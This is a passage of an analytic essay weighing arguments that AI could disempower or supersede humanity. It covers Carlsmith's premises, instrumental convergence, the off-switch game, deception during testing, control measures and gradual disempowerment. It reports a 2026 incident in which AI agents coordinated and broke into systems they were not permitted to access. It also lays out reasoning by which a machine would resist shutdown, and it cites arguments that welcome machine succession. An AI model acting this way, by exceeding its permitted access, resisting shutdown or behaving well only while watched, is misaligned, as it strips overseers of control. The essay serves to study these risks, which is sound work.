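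Pinker had already conceded part of this. According to *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he admitted in his open letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. Alexander's reply is effective against the claim that models cannot be ranked, but less so against Pinker's point about experiments, since a better reasoner still has to discover facts that nobody has recorded. But the first premise does not require an all-knowing machine. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.

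Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text and understand too little about the physical world. Even if he is right, this bears more on when AI will reach that level than on whether it will, because he expects other methods to succeed and works on them himself.

### Goals without a mind

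In this argument, a goal is a pattern of behaviour. Carlsmith uses "agentic planning" to mean that a system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. He adds "strategic awareness", meaning that this model represents fairly accurately what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adds the precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

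Developers might not build such systems at all. Carlsmith gave a 20 percent chance that there would be no strong incentive to build them, since collections of specialised programs might do the same work without any overall plan. That now looks less likely, because companies already sell systems that plan and act. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* (2026) describes programmers who no longer write code and instead supervise AI agents, which can create further agents to help them. These agents pursue the tasks people give them, but it is much less clear whether they have aims that persist from one task to the next.

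Some philosophers object that only a conscious being can want anything. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Stockfish, a chess program that defends its king and gives up pieces for a better position. People can predict its moves well by supposing that it wants to win. Yudkowsky and Soares write that whether to use the word "want" is "between you and your dictionary". An essay in the online magazine The Hinternet calls this a retreat. Its author says that the same people once predicted malign intentions and now treat whether machines have intentions as irrelevant. The author thinks much of the book's argument makes sense only if machines become conscious, so the question of their consciousness matters for predicting what they will do.

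The chess program Stockfish shows that a program can pursue a goal persistently and inventively without consciousness, at least in chess. The Hinternet's objection would defeat the second premise if consciousness were necessary for pursuing a goal across many unfamiliar situations, but nobody has established that it is. Consciousness matters a great deal to the separate question of whether people could wrong a machine by switching it off.

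### Setting the goals

Wiener worried about how people state what they want from a machine, but the machine also has to adopt the goal they state. Developers of modern AI adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well on some measure, rather than writing goals into a program line by line. Carlsmith points out that they do not directly control or understand the objectives of the resulting system. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI as grown rather than crafted. They compare this process to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who like artificial sweeteners and use contraception. The analogy has limits, because developers can to some extent look ahead, inspect their results and correct mistakes, which evolution could not do.

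In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out the right goals for itself. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Russell, who traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, says that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which will not begin trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

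The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees, arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell accepts that it might well understand, but says the trouble would not change what it does if its goal leaves out what people care about. Neither side has shown what goals trained systems will have. Bostrom's thesis covers only what is possible, and Carlsmith notes that intelligence and decent goals could still go together in practice. If they usually do, most real systems could be harmless even if the thesis is true.

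Today's chatbots seldom misread requests as literally as the monkey's paw did, which has weakened one old form of the worry. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a machine too literal to understand what its owner means would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. In a 2023 debate, published by Shapira as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, the researcher Quintin Pope made the stronger claim that the problem of giving AI the right goals had basically been solved.

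Carlsmith agrees that nobody will knowingly use a system that is useless or disobedient. He is more concerned about systems that behave well in every test. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than people and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines and business strategies. The chimpanzees cooperate, and people around the world find more and more uses for them, until some of the animals get a chance to take what they want without asking. Their good behaviour in the laboratory shows only how they act when cooperating benefits them. An AI system that knew it was being tested would also have a reason to behave well if it wanted people to use it.

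This explains how tests could fail, but not how often they will. Carlsmith thinks that training which strongly selects against visible attempts to gain power may help a lot, and he calls deception a fairly specific behaviour that requires particular incentives. He himself has considerable doubts about the third premise. He has since taken a job that bears directly on it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

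### Common intermediate aims

The fourth premise is the reason a wrong goal would cause more than an ordinary malfunction. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. Omohundro later gave the example of a chess robot in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot would play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so its harmless-sounding goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate aims.

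Russell applies this to the most common reply to the argument, that people could always switch the machine off. Even a machine with no fear of death would have a reason to resist if it recognised that it would fail at its task once switched off.

Some of this reasoning has a mathematical form. Suppose a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is assigned at random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for that goal, staying on is the best choice nine times out of ten. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which an agent can be shut down, most goals make it best to keep options open.

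The theorem describes perfect planners with goals drawn from a very wide range. Developers don't draw goals at random, and they don't produce perfect planners. Turner himself is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. In an interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* (2026), he said that technical alignment research was going better than expected, but still put the chance of doom at 25 percent.

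Pinker and LeCun reject the premise because they think it confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. Pinker has written that visions of AI taking over project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and LeCun has written that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. But Omohundro's hypothetical robot has no such instinct, and it still robs the bank to pay for tutors. Russell makes the same reply to both men. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a 2022 discussion, complained that Pinker had argued about this for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence.

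A better objection is that the argument depends on the kind of goal the machine has. The standard thought experiment, in which a machine sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, presupposes a system obsessed with a single goal, as IT之家 notes in its report on Pinker's 2026 letter. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), on the blog Responsible Intelligent Systems, similarly reads Omohundro as claiming that for a goal-seeking machine the goal always justifies the means. A machine with many aims, including obeying the law and its owner, would have reasons not to rob banks. It would have even less reason to rob them if its task ended that afternoon. Carlsmith accordingly ties the danger to objectives that reach far into the future.

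Researchers have also described machines that would have a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues considered a machine that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It does best by leaving the off switch to an owner who knows which case is real and blocks the action only when it is bad, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

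The incentive disappears once the machine is certain that the action is good, and it weakens if the owner often makes mistakes. Nobody knows how to make sure a large trained system has the right kind of uncertainty. The example still shows that the fourth premise depends on the third, because people who could reliably give a machine such a goal would remove most of its reason to resist them.

### Who would prevail

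Russell compares the advice to just switch off a superintelligence with the advice to beat AlphaGo, a champion-level Go program, by just putting stones on the right squares. The advice is correct, but no human can follow it. Other writers compare humans facing superintelligence with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a cleverer species. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from airtight, because chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while humans will control much of how they build AI.

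Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison is wrong about where human power comes from. In their view, people owe most of it to tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge, and can use AI as one more tool. They also distinguish controlling a machine from getting its goals right. Engineers limit what a program may access, monitor it, build in automatic cut-offs and have other programs check its work, all of which can help even when its goals are faulty. Because organisations adopt new methods slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to learn from failures.

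Carlsmith allows for much of this. A power-seeking system might need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time. He expects early failures in weaker systems to serve as warnings, after which companies may recall products, governments may pass laws, and countries may ban some uses. He notes that accidents reduced the use of nuclear power and that societies have declined to clone humans. But he thinks such corrections could fail if capabilities improve too fast, if competitors who take fewer precautions pull ahead, or if a system with long-term aims behaves well for years after people start using it.

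Yudkowsky and Soares consider the last problem decisive. They argue that engineers usually learn from disasters, but nobody would survive this one to try again. A method tested on systems too weak to escape must therefore work the first time on one that is strong enough. Their reasoning assumes a sharp difference between the last safe system and the first deadly one. If systems improve gradually, engineers will see partial failures in machines almost as capable as the deadly one, and people will have many other AI systems to help them. If one system improves suddenly, the experience that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on will be out of date.

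Pinker has also appealed to the safety culture of advanced societies. Russell replied that this culture did not prevent the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that when it does work, it is because people point out possible failures in advance. The two now agree on more than their tone suggests. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and legal responsibility. He thinks stories of extinction do not help with any of this.

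The exchange with Alexander turned to this question on 23 November, when Pinker (2026) opened *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 that Alexander helped to write. In the scenario, a superintelligence waits until people believe it is safe, brings them cures and wealth, and exterminates them in 2030 because they are in its way. Pinker observed that 2027, the year the forecasters had considered most likely when they published, was only about six weeks away. He also noted that their median dates were somewhat later and that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. A detailed story is always less probable than the general claim it illustrates, so a reader can reject this one and still accept the fifth premise, although forecasters who publish a vivid story invite readers to judge the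 claim by it.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the argument differently, into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones were true, so he could multiply the probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced systems that plan and understand power becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.650 |
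| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.520 |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| Some of them seek power in such ways, with more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 0.054 |
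| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result is about 5 percent. Someone who puts the third premise at 0.80 instead of 0.40 gets about 10 percent, and someone who also doubles the fifth gets about 21 percent. Someone who is certain of the first two premises and accepts Carlsmith's other numbers also gets about 10 percent. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns how hard it is to set an AI's goals and whether people could still stop a failure that had already caused enormous damage.

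Carlsmith called his numbers subjective and unstable. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Multiplying many premises can bias the result downward. A cautious person seldom gives any claim a probability near 1. Six premises at 0.9 each give 53 percent, ten give 35 percent and twenty give 12 percent, so an author can lower the answer by cutting the argument into smaller steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People may also rate the later premises too low because they fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if someone without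 a strong incentive builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith agrees that his result is a lower bound for this reason.

One reader who commented on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5 percent chance of disaster means 95 percent confidence that none will happen, which the reader thought was far too high. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith starts by asking what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland would instead ask what has to go right for the world to become safe. This choice can change the estimate a lot. If safety required three successes with an 80 percent chance each, the chance of achieving all three would be only 51 percent.

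Pinker draws the opposite lesson from the length of the chain. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accuses those who fear AI of abstract reasoning that adds "one dubious assumption after another". Carlsmith's defence, made in his reply to the commenter, applies to both sides: leaving a claim in one piece can hide how many things must be true at once. He also tried a version with three premises (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20), which again came to about 5 percent, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. The calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling how large the risk is.

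### What computability theory proves

Some writers claim there is already a mathematical proof that superintelligence cannot be controlled. They usually mean *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) by Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, which builds on work Alan Turing published in 1936.

It follows from Turing's work that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

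The same reasoning works for harm. A perfect harm checker would be able to tell, for every program, whether running it would ever harm humans. If someone adds a harmful instruction to the end of any harmless program, the combined program does harm only if the original part stops, because otherwise it never reaches that instruction. The checker would therefore also reveal whether any such program stops, which is impossible. So no general procedure can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless.

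The theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. It is easy to show that a program that prints one word and stops will stop, and engineers have proved important properties of much larger programs, including some operating systems. Developers can also refuse to run any program they cannot prove safe. They would reject many harmless programs, but the theorem does not forbid a checker that errs only in that direction. They can restrict themselves to designs that are easy to check. They can also control a system without predicting everything it will do, as a driver controls a car.

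The theorem also applies to programs that play chess or edit text, and nobody concludes that these are beyond control. The mathematics also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. The practical difficulty is that nobody has a workable method of proving that a large AI system is harmless, or even a definition of "harm" precise enough to use in a proof. This serious gap in knowledge exists because these systems are so large and hard to understand, and better methods might close it.

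### The incidents of 2026

When *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* appeared in 2023, there were no public examples of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes. Since then, AI agents under test have accessed external systems without permission. In July 2026, according to Singal, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate and coordinate in ways the company had not anticipated. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and into some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it.

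The break-in supports the second premise, since the agents pursued an objective over many steps and worked together on it. It also supports the third, because OpenAI did not want them to do any of this. It partly supports the fourth. The agents took access that nobody had given them, much as Omohundro's chess robot would, but the break-in alone does not show that they did so because it was useful for their task. The failure to notice also weakens the hope that companies will catch every warning in time.

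But the agents were being tested on hacking skills, so breaking into computers was close to what people had asked of them. They ignored the limits of their task, which is different from having a lasting aim of their own or trying to keep people from switching them off. The damage was far less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. OpenAI was able to act against the agents after it found out, and in September it decided not to release its newest model because of safety concerns. Carlsmith had hoped for corrections of this kind, though here they depended on a warning from the victim.

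The incident does little to decide between the strong version of the argument and the milder ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect agents to behave like this, and so would someone who thinks engineers will fix such faults one by one. Raising Carlsmith's third probability from 0.40 to 0.60 because of the incident would increase his result from 5.1 to 7.7 percent. The fifth probability concerns machines that people could no longer stop, which the agents of July 2026 were not.

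## The argument that AI would supersede humanity

The argument that AI would supersede humanity covers three claims: that machines will replace people at work, in the decisions that shape society, and as the dominant kind of being. This can happen without AI escaping human control, though people often mention the two fears together. A company could keep complete control of every AI system it owns and still use those systems to make people unnecessary.

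### Replacement by obedient machines

Jobs are the simplest case. If a program keeps accounts exactly as its owner instructs, the owner can dismiss the accountants, and the more reliably the program obeys, the less the owner risks by dismissing them.

People take longer to hand over decisions. An official might approve claims for disability benefit on a program's recommendation. At first she reads every file. After a year without a serious mistake, her office gives her ten times as many claims, and she starts signing without reading. The program follows the ministry's rules throughout and she is free to overrule it, but she no longer knows enough about any claim to want to. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts this kind of change as disempowerment if the spread of AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape, even though no machine has seized power.

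*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a higher standard for calling such a loss permanent. Humans would have to lose both their influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of regaining it, though they might remain numerous and prosperous. Automation figures alone are not enough to establish either loss.

Humans are dominant today because they own the property, run the organisations and decide what happens to other species. Machines could take over that position while following orders. Suppose a founder tells an AI system to run her company after her death and spend all the profits on more machines. The system does so for centuries, much as a charitable trust carries out a dead donor's wishes. If enough owners gave such orders, most of the world's land and energy could be used to carry out the instructions of dead owners, and living people would have little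 say. Butler's 1863 letter pictured a similar outcome, in which machines treat humans kindly.

Each claim can also come true without the others. People without jobs could still govern themselves if they had another income and kept the vote, and warehouse workers can keep their jobs while taking every instruction from software.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to show how AI replacing people at work could lead to it superseding them in other areas. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from always. This is partly because people deliberately influence these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate efforts,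 and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

A café sells coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living from it, and its customers can pay because someone needs their work too. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. If AI does the work, workers no longer receive most of the income, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

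A government that depends on taxpayers, skilled workers, officials and willing recruits has a reason to build schools and widen the vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government that lives on taxes from AI companies to today's rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. Rentier states tax their citizens lightly, buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less need to listen to anyone else. The AI-funded government would also not have to worry that police officers might refuse an order if machines did its policing.

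Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may outlast the need that helped to create them.

Culture depends on people in a different way, since a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear with them. If machines write, recommend and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea can keep spreading even if it ruins the people who believe it. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Conversations that users posted and newspaper articles about Sydney became training data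 for later models. Other companies' models now adopt a similar manner after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

Even a healthy state might struggle to correct a failing economy. If it paid an income to everyone who had lost a wage, those citizens would depend on its payments and lose the influence they had when it needed their taxes. Companies that grow rich from AI can also lobby and advertise, which makes it harder to pass laws that protect human work.

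AI could supersede humanity through ordinary competition, without any machine plotting against people. A firm that has people check every decision may lose customers to a faster firm that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival countries. Each system can do what its users ask while society as a whole moves further from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live well while their share of wealth and influence keeps shrinking. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways livelier than ever although they remain marginal in the states around them. In the worse outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people cannot afford necessities even though the economy appears rich.

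The argument is convincing on why ordinary people would lose bargaining power, but less so on why they would lose nearly all of it and never recover any. That outcome depends on what happens to wages, who owns the machines and whether anyone resists.

### Wages when machines do everything better

Economists have a standard answer to the fear that machines will take all the work. According to David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The economics blogger Noah Smith used this principle in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) to argue that people could keep well-paid work as long as computing power remains scarce.

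Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce $1,000 worth of research or balance ten sets of accounts, while a person can produce $10 worth of research or balance one set. The machine is better at both, but each set of accounts takes time it could have used to produce $100 worth of research. Its owner therefore gains by paying a person less than $100 per set to balance the accounts, and the person gains by charging more than the $10 they could have made from an hour of research.

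This works only while an hour of machine time is worth $1,000. That price is a good reason to build more machines. As more are built, they take on research of less and less value, and the price may fall until it barely covers the cost of building and running a machine. No employer will pay a bookkeeper more than a tenth of the price of a machine-hour, because a machine does ten times as much work in an hour. This example assumes that a person needs to earn $3 an hour to live.

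| Price of a machine-hour | Highest wage for an hour of bookkeeping | Enough to live on? |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | Yes |
| $100 | $10 | Yes |
| $30 | $3 | Just |
| $5 | $0.50 | No |

The person in the bottom row still has a comparative advantage in accounts, because they give up less research per set of accounts than the machine does. Ricardo's principle shows who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and lorries arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and stabling. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

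Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, but if their use raised the price of land and electricity until people needed $12 an hour to live, the $10 wage would not be enough either. A government could raise the highest wage by taxing machine time. A $25 tax would raise the price of a machine-hour from $5 to $30 and the highest wage to $3, but it would also make everything the machines produce more expensive. People may also keep paying for a human priest or a live musician whatever a machine costs, if they still have money.

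Computing power could stay scarce for a long time. The technology commentator Prakash Narayanan told Shapira that data centres take time to build and that somebody has to pay for them. But rising wages in the meantime would not refute the fear. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow and then collapse before machines can do every task. They grow while machines do most steps of a job cheaply, because the few steps that need a person become more valuable. They collapse later because too many people compete for the steps that remain.

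### Owners and rebels

The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that some people would own the machines and so would not need a wage. If AI systems keep no wages, all the income they produce goes to their human owners. If the law let them keep wages, cheap copying might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. The essay therefore predicts that a few people will become extremely powerful while most lose influence. It is hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies would all lose power if their own AI systems truthfully warned them of what was coming, since so few people would need to agree on a response. The essay's guess is that a future in which every human loses power, even though AI systems do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration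 of power or a catastrophe with disobedient AI.

This objection is fairly strong against the claim that all humans would lose power. But it gives little reassurance to people who own no shares and have no work to withhold, because their position might be the same whether a machine or a billionaire makes the decisions.

Owners' share of wealth might also shrink. Suppose two companies start with equal assets and both earn 20 percent a year. The owners of one spend a quarter of its earnings on themselves, so it grows by 15 percent a year, while the other reinvests everything in machines. After fifty years, the owners who spent money hold about 11 percent of the combined assets, but they are more than a thousand times richer than when they started. Kulveit and colleagues would call this a relative loss of power, but many people would be very happy with the result unless the other company used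 its advantage against them.

People may also resist long before things get that far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include every feedback that makes matters worse but leave out those that would slow the decline. His examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. He expects different outcomes in the European Union, China and the United States because their laws and labour markets differ. He thinks serious conflict between those who depend on AI and those who lose out because of it is at least as plausible as a quiet decline.

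Jedlička is right that a society doesn't usually slide into ruin without noticing, but his historical cases are less encouraging. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting success. The writers could stop production because the studios needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would lose that kind of leverage, so resistance would be most effective early, when the danger is hardest to prove.

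### Natural selection and domestication

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) draws a darker conclusion from the same competition. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions without genes, because they differ in their aims and abilities, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers copy the systems that work best.

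Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense because it leaves more offspring of its own. An AI system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it.

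Even a small advantage can be enough for systems that cut corners in this way to become the majority. If they start as 1 percent of the population and spread 10 percent faster per generation than the rest, they make up half of it after about 48 generations and 99 percent after about 97. With a new generation every week, reaching 99 percent takes less than two years.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think these conditions are too weak to support the conclusion. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the wild, variation is mostly blind and traits pass from parents to offspring, while engineers plan their changes, redesign whole systems at once and borrow from competitors. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers fits this description of engineering, since Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based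 on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Breeders can make animals compete fiercely and still end up with docile ones, because they decide which animals reproduce. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry gives the example of dogs, which people have bred to be friendly and obedient. In the calculation above, if companies and regulators find and withdraw 15 percent of the corner-cutting systems in each generation, those systems lose 6.5 percent on the others instead of gaining 10 percent (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935), and gradually disappear.

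However, the withdrawals have to be effective, and Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful also helps a product spread. Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision would be a grave danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry finds it strange that people pay so much less attention to natural selection, which is known to produce aggressive creatures, than to the more speculative idea that any intelligent system will seek power.

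Domestication addresses the fear that machines would become selfish, but an obedient machine can still do harm. People have bred guard dogs, for example, to obey their owners and bite strangers. A company might select AI systems that are perfectly loyal to it and ruthless towards its workers, customers and competitors, and that would be enough to cause much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

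### The gorilla comparison

Boudry and Friederich also discuss what Russell calls the gorilla problem. Humans and gorillas share an ancestor that lived about 10 million years ago, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans, their more intelligent relatives, decide. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

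LeCun's point that machines have no evolved urge to dominate is a weak objection here, because a machine without that urge could still take resources from humans in the course of its work for someone else. People who cleared forests where gorillas lived did so because they wanted land for farms and mines, not because they wanted to dominate gorillas.

A better objection is that gorillas never designed humans, owned them or gave them instructions. A reader's comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* changes the comparison to allow for this. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests. Other humans care only about their own growth and security. The representatives can see what is happening, but however loyal they are, they can save the forest only if they have enough power. Bales argues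 that even if AI systems gained vast power, someone would still have to show that humans would lose theirs as a result. One group can sometimes gain power without another losing it, but in the monkeys' case much depends on who gets the forest.

### Wang's warning against a handover

In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published a warning about both losing control of AI and being superseded by it. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that AI would probably become the main source of progress in nearly every field. He found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without limits, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

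Wang also rejected the "lazy" view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the industry only has to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He wanted technology that gives all humans more agency, and by that standard an obedient superintelligence that ran everything would still be a failure. He thought that giving people more agency would require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

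Wang was much less clear about the alternative. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Fithian proposed an immediate halt to training new frontier models, followed by an agreement with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein dismissed the idea that superintelligence is coming at all and said the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

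In a second post, Wang said that Meta had delayed its model Muse for months to work on safety. He added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve people and customers, and less of it to make AI improve itself. That might slow the approach of superintelligence, but it would do little to prevent the handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which happens because customers find AI so useful. Wang's statement is weak evidence about how likely any of this is, since it also presented his company as the responsible one. It does show that the fear of supersession has reached the people building the technology.

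### People who welcome machine successors

Some researchers would be glad to see machines take over. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture instead of its genes. He later wrote that people should give these descendants every advantage and bow out once they can no longer contribute. His forecasts helped alarm the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 urged people to give up such research.

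Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity or decides how the world should be run. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably take over. He considers this a great step in the history of the universe, from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to things that intelligent beings design.

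Governments have sometimes agreed to limit a technology without a world authority, so his first step is weaker than it looks. Even if all the steps are correct, they only predict succession, and people don't have to welcome it just because it is inevitable.

Another defence appeals to fairness between kinds of minds. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls a party at which Larry Page, one of Google's founders, accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring beings made of carbon over those made of silicon. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, replied to Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it with the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. But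 the aristocrats' children could join the class that replaced their own by becoming lawyers or factory owners, whereas humans could not join the AIs that replaced them unless they could become machines.

Critics see this as a betrayal of humanity, because a handful of engineers would be giving away a future that belongs to billions of people who never agreed to it. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams considered a similar case, where wise and benevolent aliens conclude that the universe would be better off without humans. Williams thought that a human who sided with the aliens on impartial grounds would have misunderstood the situation, and that the remaining question is which side one is on. On this view, loyalty to humanity is more like loyalty to one's family than like racism. Such loyalty has limits, however, and wouldn't justify cruelty to conscious machines.

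Even committed supporters of AI may object to it replacing humanity. Narayanan left the "effective accelerationist" movement, which wants AI to advance as fast as possible, partly because of its enthusiasm for a future after humans. He told Shapira that destroying humanity for the sake of progress is "beyond the pale". Yet he sees a 5 percent chance that by 2050 every human will have exchanged their body for a silicon one, and doesn't count this as doom. People may see a future as survival rather than succession if they think the new beings would still be themselves.

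The charge of betrayal is that succession crosses a moral boundary, so evidence that the successors would be gentle does not rebut it. Someone who objects for this reason could want to avoid superintelligence even if engineers made it perfectly safe.

### A peaceful replacement

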